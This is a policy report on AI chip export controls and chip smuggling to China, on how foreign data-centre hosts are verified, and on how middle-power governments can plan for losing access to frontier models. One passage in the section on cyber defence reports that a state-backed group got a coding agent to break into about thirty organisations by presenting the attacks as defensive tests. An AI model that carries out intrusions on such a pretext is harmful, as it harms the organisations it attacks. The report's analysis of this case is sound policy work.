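The United States attaches conditions to chips and models partly because it fears they will reach China through a partner country, with or without its government's help. Capability can leak in four ways. Smugglers can ship chips onward, or a Chinese company can rent them over the internet. An intruder or a disloyal employee can copy a model's weights. A competitor can use distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

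| Leak | What the recipient gets | Can chip controls stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Computing power for years | In part: the sale is illegal, but officials have to find out about it |
| Remote rental | Computing power while the contract lasts | Since November 2026, above a threshold |
| Stolen weights | A complete model | No, though the thief needs chips to run it |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skill | No, though the training takes chips |

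Even the chip controls in the first two rows are weaker than they look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after the sale and whether it has moved to another country, but provide no way to do so.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The central estimate is slightly less than the computing power of the 300,000 chips promised to Qatar, if those are GB200-class chips.

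Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. One added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, equal to about 282,000 H100s, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered schemes. This gave the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each probably handles, which gave about 700,000. The range of uncertainty is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

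CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000, but it uses part of CNAS's method, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors say a front company bought the servers and sent most of them to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, conspired with Liaw to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.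 Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate, so its list may count some chips twice.

No court has tested these allegations. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial and that Shao, who faces up to 30 years in prison, is a fugitive.

Smaller cases also involve false paperwork and a stop in Southeast Asia. In October 2026 the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian business, was arrested over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, according to *5G CATS* (2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes three arrests over an order for 750 servers worth $170 million. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 B300 servers.

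Penalties so far are small compared with the trade. Fortune (2026) reported that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in a year over semiconductor technology sent to China, but $252 million of that came from one maker of chip-manufacturing equipment.

### Chips rented from abroad

A Chinese company can get most of the benefit of smuggled chips by renting chips in Malaysia, and such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model there on about 300 rented servers, and planned to take the results home. A trained model's weights are easy to carry, since even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on one drive.

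Chinese companies can rent large numbers of chips abroad. In March 2026 the same newspaper reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, through a cloud company in Malaysia. At 40,000 TPP each, they total about 120 times the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, so Chinese companies have access to more computing power than it includes.

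The November rule also leaves a gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of twenty unrelated operators and stay under the limit at every one. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, but the twenty operators would have no reason to know about one another. Training one large model across twenty sites would be very slow, but running a finished model for customers would work well.

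### Stolen weights and distillation

Serving a model from a foreign data centre requires loading its weights onto machines there. BIS dropped its general licence requirement for exporting closed weights when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, though Woodward and Rogoyski note that the legal authority for the requirement remains. When Stargate UAE opens, OpenAI's weights will presumably be stored in a building that G42 owns.

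The best-documented leak through a customer was small. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had posted a compressed copy of a Mistral model online.

Model weights are large enough that limiting outbound traffic can make them slow to steal. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second sends out only about 1.6 megabytes of text a second, at four bytes per token. If the network equipment blocks anything faster, copying Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights through that rack would take 20 days. The limit has to apply to each rack separately, because a 200-megawatt site has about 1,400 racks, and a limit on their combined traffic would allow someone to copy the weights in about 20 minutes. The operator also has to encrypt the drives, because someone could carry one out.

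Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can transfer capabilities without any theft of model weights or shipment of chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $400,000 at Claude Opus 4.7's list price of $25 per million output tokens, or about a seventh of the price of one rack of current Nvidia chips. Each account would have averaged only about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few months, so a lab trying to detect distillation has to look for similar questions across many accounts.

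Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese rivals need accounts or resellers in other countries, and a partner country can help by checking who is behind its local resellers. American law so far has little on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal for the standards agency NIST to write guidance for labs.

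### What a host has to run

In 2024, BIS opened its "validated end-user" scheme to foreign data centres. Operators that met its physical and computer-security standards in advance could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The physical standards require guarded halls, vetted staff, a log of everyone who enters and a register of every chip's serial number. Approved operators must also report to BIS twice a year.

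Know-your-customer rules require the operator to find out who is really renting. The operator needs more than a name and an address because the American rule depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, as a legal note on Mondaq stresses. A Malaysian start-up owned by a Shanghai company through a Cayman Islands holding company therefore counts as Chinese.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Avellar and Grunewald rate the main checks based on their own judgement rather than test results.

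| Check | Effectiveness | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Forged papers, shell companies |
| Customer checks before a sale | Medium | Hidden owners; no help once the chips are delivered |
| Audits of how much computing each customer gets | Medium | Splitting a job among several accounts |
| Live video tours | Medium | Staged rooms or AI-generated video |
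| Inspectors on site | High | Dummy servers |
| Location signals from the chip | High | Faked timing; no signal while a chip is in transit |

Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. Light in a cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia. However, someone who controls the trusted server could fake the result.

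None of this reveals whether a Chinese customer is renting the chip remotely. Only the operator's records can show that, and the operator has a financial interest in keeping the customer.

### How a breach would come to light

Suppose a host has 35,000 chips, as many as G42 or HUMAIN could buy under their first approvals, and someone ships 1,000 of them to China.

Stolen chips would first stop responding to location checks, but chips also stop responding when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which operators replaced about 0.45% of chips a year, which would be about 13 a month at this site. If 1,000 chips stopped responding in one month, it would stand out. A thief could hide 13 a month among the failures, but would need more than six years to remove 1,000.

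An inspector who then checks 100 chips at random has a 94% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips were missing, the chance would fall to 25%, and the inspector would need to check about 1,000 to be fairly sure of finding one.

The sampling calculations hold only if the inspector chooses which machines to check. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels, then stuck them on fake servers to show American officers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector can detect fake servers by switching on the machines and checking the chips' signatures. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest ordering owners to send a few randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

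Investigators have found most breaches much more slowly, by comparing shipping and payment records months or years later. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since the other chips could have been in a warehouse or on a ship. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

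BIS cannot do many more inspections by itself. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They want private auditors to do much of the inspecting, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

### The bills in Congress

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval that three export-control bills needed to join the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law.

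The Chip Security Act matters most to hosts. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to any foreign country. Even a ministry in Kenya that needs no licence would have to accept some form of checking, though the Secretary could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman objects that periodic visits give a smuggler time to prepare and that the deadlines are too long. The first objection is a good one, given the dummy servers.

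The chip industry's trade association said the bill's tracking requirements might not be feasible. Nvidia, a member, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's private answer is more believable because the company is already developing location software for its Blackwell chips.

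The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend the export-control statute to cover remote access to rented chips. That would settle doubts about whether BIS had the authority to issue its November rule. The Cloud Security Act, a weaker proposal from June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

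### Attacks on the buildings

Guards and audits do not protect data centres from drone attacks. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it as well. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fire-fighting systems.

Cloud companies build each region from several separate sites so that customers can survive the loss of one. Amazon's Emirati region has three, and two were badly impaired at once. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, but a ministry cannot do that if its own rules require data to stay in the country. Before a war starts, such a ministry needs an emergency exception to those rules and an encrypted copy of its data abroad.

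Gulf campuses make attractive targets because a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion and an attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. The reported plan to spread the rest of the Emirati campus over several sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but each extra site needs its own guards and inspections. An attack would also make smuggling harder to detect, because thousands of chips would go offline at once and an owner could list stolen chips as destroyed unless inspectors counted the wreckage.

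### Is the Gulf a back door to China?

According to ThePrint, American officials were already worried in 2024 that the Middle East could become a conduit for chips that China cannot buy. Critics of the July 2026 rule argue that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). According to an October 2025 Financial Times report, American intelligence concluded in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later improved Chinese missiles. G42 called the report false and defamatory.

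The planned campus is so large that diverting even a small share of its chips would be serious. One per cent of its 2.5 million chips is 25,000, with the computing power of about 63,000 H100s. That is a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

Supporters of the sales point to the safeguards. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, according to the Federal Register, and the July rule left its restrictions on forbidden users and uses in place (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*). American companies will use most of the campus, and G42 has agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the criticism inaccurate and said the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise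 UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 profits from the rule, but its authorisation expires in April 2027, so it has much more to lose by cheating than a shell company with one big order. Epoch AI's list of alleged smugglers includes no Gulf data centre, although the largest sites there have yet to open.

Another reply is that refusing chips would send Gulf buyers to Huawei. That argument is weak for now, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reported a similar argument for selling chips to China itself, that Beijing has its own advanced technology and American firms might as well compete. Some China experts answered that a country with comparable chips would not need to smuggle on this scale.

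A stronger reply is that Washington now lets China buy chips directly. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* estimates that the January 2026 policy could allow sales of 700,000 to 900,000 H200s. If China bought that many, they would give it more computing power than all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, and a leak of a few thousand chips from Abu Dhabi would make little difference.

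But that reply does not cover the newest chips. The Emirates can buy Blackwells, which are a generation ahead of the H200, and a bill in the defence package would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. If it passes, Chinese companies will have more reason to look for Blackwells in the Gulf, and renting them would be easier to hide than shipping them. Abu Dhabi could answer its critics by letting an outside auditor publish how much of G42's capacity foreign companies rent and where those companies' ultimate parents are based.

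## Preparing for access to be withdrawn

A buyer that follows every rule can still lose access to its AI. In June 2026, customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 went without the model for 18 days because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. A ministry should assume that this will happen again with a model it relies on. Most of the preparation costs little if it starts early.

### Six preparations

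A ministry should start by listing everything that would stop working if access were withdrawn. Its own AI contracts are easy to identify, but other dependencies are hidden inside ordinary products, such as a case-management system whose vendor sends documents to an American model. A crude way to find them is to block the main AI suppliers' internet addresses for an hour on a quiet Sunday and see what breaks. The list should record which company runs each model, which country's laws apply to that company, and who could still do the work by hand.

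The next job is to rank the services by how long each can be down before someone is harmed or the ministry breaks the law. A hospital and a tax office might end up with something like this:

| Service | Longest tolerable outage | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous drug combinations | Minutes | Older rule-based software that never stops running |
| Sorting emergency calls | Minutes | Trained staff |
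| Drafting hospital discharge letters | Two days | A second supplier |
| Processing tax refunds | One week | An open-weight model on domestic chips |
| Translating press releases | Months | Nothing |

Departments will want to call all their services critical, so whoever runs the exercise should limit the number in the top group.

The ministry then needs a second supplier that is subject to another country's laws. OpenAI is a good backup if Anthropic goes bankrupt, but one American order could cut off both. Mistral or a local cloud company that runs open-weight models would be a better choice, though neither is fully independent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as an investor and customer. But an order to an American lab would not cut off Mistral's models.

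The ministry can switch suppliers quickly only if its software sends requests through a gateway, a program that translates them into each supplier's format. Simple summarization tasks can move in minutes, but AI agents may need weeks of retesting because engineers tune the agents' instructions to how one model behaves. Sending 5% of ordinary work to the second supplier all year keeps the accounts open and the staff in practice.

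An open-weight model protects a ministry against losing both its American and Chinese suppliers. The ministry should store its own copy of the weights and the software that runs them, test the model on a few hundred old cases with known answers, and repeat the test when a better model appears. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by three to six months, which is tolerable for most office work. The bigger danger is that instructions written for Claude won't work on an open-weight model such as Kimi, and that the ministry will discover this only during an outage.

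A backup model needs chips inside the country. A government that waits until a cut-off to rent them will compete with every other customer who lost the same service. It can instead own a shared reserve, or pay a domestic data centre for priority use of its chips in an emergency. Brookings suggests that several countries jointly buy and maintain stocks of advanced chips. Reserved chips go out of date even when unused, so it makes more sense to run low-priority work on them that can stop at an hour's notice.

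Contracts offer the least protection because no clause can make an American company disobey an American order. But a ministry can ask for terms the company could still lawfully meet under such an order, such as prompt notice, continued access to older models (Anthropic's kept working in June), no charges during an outage, and the return of its documents and training examples in a usable format. It should also require its other software vendors to disclose which models they use. A small ministry will usually have to accept standard terms unless it buys jointly with others.

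### Eighteen days without the model

Suppose a tax authority receives 30,000 cases every working day. Its 500 officials can just keep up by checking an AI model's drafts, which lets each of them clear 60 cases a day. Each could clear only 20 by hand, or 50 with an open-weight model that needs more correcting. The supplier switches off the authority's usual model for 12 working days. Once it is restored, the officials work overtime to clear an extra 3,000 cases a day.

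| | No fallback | Fallback chosen but not prepared | Fallback tested, chips reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days by hand | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Working days on the open-weight model | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Backlog when the model returns | 240,000 cases | 180,000 cases | 90,000 cases |
| Time to clear it | 16 weeks | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Overtime, at $30 per official per day | $1.2 million | $900,000 | $450,000 |

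An outage of two and a half weeks causes four months of delays in an office with no fallback. If a third of cases are refunds averaging $1,000, the office owes $80 million in refunds when access to the model is restored, compared with $30 million if it has a tested fallback.

The fallback costs little if agencies share it. At the rate assumed earlier for heavy use of AI agents, 500 officials need about 11 current chips. A rack of 72 costs roughly $1.5 million a year, and the four engineers who maintain it cost another $600,000. The tax office's share would be about $320,000 a year. The fallback saves the office $750,000 in overtime per outage, so it pays for itself if an outage this long happens every two or three years. An office that had to pay for the whole rack would need almost three such outages a year to justify it on overtime savings alone.

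The backlog depends most on how well officials can still do the work by hand. Without AI this office would need 1,500 officials, and it has 500. If half of the 500 joined after the model was introduced and have never handled a case without it, the backlog with no fallback reaches 300,000 cases. A yearly drill would keep officials in practice and show whether the fallback works.

A hospital cannot make up for a missed warning with overtime six weeks later, so it should keep the older system running alongside the model for anything in the top two rows of the first table, even though this means paying for both.

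### Carnegie's four worlds

How much a fallback is worth depends on how good the free models are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that two variables should drive a middle power's strategy. One is the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best models are ahead of free or low-priced ones. The other is the speed of progress at the frontier, and together the two variables define four possible worlds.

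| World | Progress | Gap | Best choice for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot easily do without |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Qualify for the trusted tier and negotiate clear terms for staying in it |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rebuild public services and firms around cheap models quickly |
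| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Spend on skills and steady adoption, and shop around for models |

The choice for Chokepoint World comes from the Carnegie researchers. The other three are inferred from the two variables and the names of the worlds.

Losing access is most dangerous in Chokepoint World, where a few companies build systems that nobody can copy, partly because labs learn to block distillation, and the American lead over China grows. Washington then has both a reason and the means to restrict the best models. A government with an open-weight fallback could keep its offices running, but its rivals would have far better tools. In the two worlds where the American lead is small, a cut-off is mostly a nuisance, and the greater risk is that a country adopts AI too slowly.

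Winter-Levy and colleagues say the world may move between these boxes over time. A country can also be in two at once, because the gap is already small for writing letters and handling tax cases but still large for breaking into software. A government could sensibly plan for cheap, plentiful AI in its tax office and restricted AI in its cyber agency.

The Carnegie researchers think that leverage at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. They point to Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But Taiwan needed decades to become indispensable, and a country like Peru or Kenya is unlikely to manage it in time.

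### Leverage from machines and memory

The Netherlands and South Korea already have such positions because of ASML's chip-printing machines and Korean-made memory. If the United States cut off Dutch ministries' access to frontier AI, the Dutch government could in principle delay ASML's deliveries.

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, expects Washington to answer an independent frontier AI project with tariffs, less intelligence sharing and a block on Nvidia chips. He thinks middle powers would then have to threaten to throttle or divert their own supplies. Brookings argues that presenting those supplies as instruments of pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid, and that mutual dependence restrains both sides better if nobody turns it into a threat.

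The threat also works too slowly. A lab can switch off a model in an evening, while a halt in ASML's deliveries would mainly affect factories that haven't opened yet. Halting Korean memory chip deliveries would hurt American chip companies within months, but the Korean firms would lose their best customers, and South Korea depends on American troops for its defence. Neither the Dutch nor the South Korean government would halt deliveries over an 18-day outage.

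So far there is little evidence that leverage helps a country get or keep access. The June order applied to Dutch and Korean users as it did to everyone else abroad. The Financial Times listed both countries as having Glasswing members, but it also listed New Zealand, which has no comparable position in the chip industry. Leverage may still deter a long, deliberate cut-off, which nobody has tried yet.

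### Acting together

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who operates a system and under which law. Governments would promise to buy from one another's suppliers, giving those suppliers steady revenue and the operating data to improve their products.

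Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and would be a natural partner. However, its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so such a coalition would still depend on US chips.

Money is a serious obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. The EU's July 2026 tender for gigafactories, for instance, offers at most €10 billion of public money. European governments also still compete for the data centres and the jobs.

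Washington might object as well. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, which began work in July with 29 founding members. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could cover a club of Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

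Chatham House, a think tank in London, proposes a cheaper form of cooperation. Its June paper, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), calls on governments to expand the role of the existing network of AI safety institutes, which shares information about risks, so that it can also respond to emergencies. The paper suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels between governments and labs. It argues that aligning with a superpower brings real benefits but does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Chatham House's February paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), lists alignment as one of four routes for middle powers, along with specialising in part of the supply chain, pooling resources and hedging between suppliers.

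That would have helped in the Medicare case, where a warning sat in the wrong inbox, but it would not restore a model that Washington had ordered a lab to switch off. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) recommends that Britain advance this cooperation. Britain has the best testers, but a few weeks earlier the White House had interrupted their access to new models with a request to two companies. A network that relies on Britain for early information about American models would have the same weakness.

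### Managed dependence

*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a strategy from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, is based on the view that Australia will go on depending on American models. Many allies also practise managed dependence without calling it that. They accept that they depend on American models and try to shape the terms.

Forethought, a research group, has suggested three things a government could offer in return for guaranteed access. The government could host secure data centres for a frontier lab, which would also give the lab more bargaining power with its own government. It could use the lab's models so heavily that cutting the country off would be expensive. It could also buy shares in the labs once they list on a stock exchange.

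These ideas give a lab good reasons to keep serving a country, but in June a lab's own government stopped it from serving customers it wanted to keep. The order applied to the Emirates even though the Emirati fund MGX already owned part of Anthropic. Heavy use also exposes the country to more harm if access ends. The lab would lose some revenue, while the country could be without a working tax office for weeks.

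Washington can sometimes cut off access without issuing an order. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American satellite company Planet Labs announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely at the White House's request, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*. Managed dependence is still the right policy for most office work, where a fallback exists, but it is a poor policy for the things a country needs most when it disagrees with Washington.

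### A national capability for cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of cyber defence. Their main evidence is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations by presenting the attacks as tests of their defences. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later estimated that one AI attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65.

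Since most countries cannot train a frontier model, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access, domestic control over running models, open-weight models as a hedge, computing power shared within a region, and training for specialists.

The AI hacking campaigns seen so far, on Woodward and Rogoyski's own evidence, got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A ministry that fixed those would be safer than one that bought a reserve of chips and left them alone, and it would spend less. Woodward and Rogoyski also want continued spending on basic security. They treat the loss of frontier models as a future danger that grows as the models improve, which seems right. A cyber agency needs the basics now, but it should also start negotiating for access now, because an open-weight fallback is weakest at the work the agency does.

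### Is the drive for sovereignty a mistake?

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) argues that middle powers should adapt frontier AI to their own needs rather than compete to build it. These countries don't control whether or how frontier AI gets built, but they have working economies and bureaucracies that AI could transform. On this view, funding a national model that will always trail the leaders takes money away from changing how hospitals and tax offices work.

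The argument is strong as long as foreign models stay available, but four months after it appeared, two of them became unavailable overnight. Leicht had anticipated this problem in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* (2025), arguing that economic ties would be enough only while AI remained mainly a civilian technology, and that middle powers would need strategic leverage as governments began to treat AI as a security matter.

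Leicht has since gone much further. According to Reed, who published the interview with him, he now thinks allied democracies should build frontier models together, for something like $500 billion over four years. He compares the project to a warplane, which a country buys to have rather than to make money. The project would cost about $125 billion a year, roughly three times Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so the project could fall behind before its first data centres opened.

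Leicht has also proposed an "Alliance Engine", in which American labs would supply models to European industry and Europe would supply factories, data and expertise, making each side too dependent on the other to break the agreement. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She asks who would control the system and collect the profits once a factory runs on an American model. She says Europe already lost that contest in cloud computing and would lose it again in its factories.

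Caffarra is right to ask this question, which India's software companies also face. Her answer is that Europe must build its own stack, but Europe would still lose out while it waits for one. A manufacturer can reduce the danger of losing access by keeping its own data and ensuring that a second model can run the same machines.

### What governments have done together

Canada has gone furthest in public. Prime Minister Mark Carney travelled to Europe in September 2026, during what ABC News' *Carney heads to Europe for high-stakes speech and deeper EU ties* (2026) described as an intensifying trade war with the United States. On 17 September he told the European Parliament that he welcomed the European Commission president's proposal to make Canada the EU's first associate member. President Trump had already threatened Canada over its push for closer ties, according to The Irish Times' *Europe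 and Canada 'not fair weather allies', Carney tells European Parliament* (2026). Canada's opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, also attacked the idea, and Carney promised a final vote in Parliament (BNN Bloomberg's *PM Carney welcomes 'ambition' in EU relationship* (2026)).

The visit led to a summit in Montréal on 30 October, where the two sides launched an "Alliance for the Future" and more than twenty measures. The main AI measure was Canada's entry into EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER in Germany. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also reported a finished digital trade agreement and upcoming talks on joining the EU's next research programme. The two sides will work out what associate membership means over the following months.

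The agreement is useful to researchers but does little to keep services running if access is withdrawn. JUPITER is a shared research machine with American chips, and a Canadian tax office could not move its work there during an outage. The agreement matters more as a framework for cooperation. Canada was the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's joint defence-purchasing scheme, according to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. A similar scheme for AI would be close to the joint buying that Brookings recommends.

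Britain's efforts are at an earlier stage. In April Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Smaller countries have mostly shared advice. Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI "playbook" in 2024 for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. None of these projects would yet keep a public service running if an American model became unavailable.

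### Lessons from sovereign oil

Yew and colleagues compare companies that now sell "sovereign AI" with the Western oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The oil companies signed concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land. The host governments were formally sovereign, but foreign firms controlled the industry their economies depended on.

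The comparison fits the Gulf data centres fairly well. The host provides the land and collects income, while an American company decides who uses the machines. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the British company withdrew its technicians and organised a boycott, and production collapsed. Similarly, a government that seized a foreign data centre today would hold the chips, but the lab could delete its model remotely and Nvidia would send no replacements.

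The comparison with oil is weaker on who gains power over time because, as Yew and colleagues point out, oil companies came to get something the host already had, while AI companies bring the resource with them. Saudi Arabia signed its main concession in 1933, won half the profits in 1950 and owned the whole company by 1980. It could wait because the oil was in its ground and the wells could not be moved. Chips lose much of their value in about four years, so the host has to go back to its supplier for new ones long before it could win similar terms. Oil does support the case for chokepoints, since ASML is more like an oil field than any data centre in Abu Dhabi is.

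Most middle powers are in a similar position to oil importers in the 1970s. After the Arab embargo of 1973, Western importers founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports and share supplies in an emergency. A reserve of chips and open-weight models would be easier to keep in one way, since running a model does not use it up, but it would need newer chips every few years and a better model every few months. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier actually transfers. A practical test would be whether local engineers could run the service for 18 days with the supplier's staff locked out.
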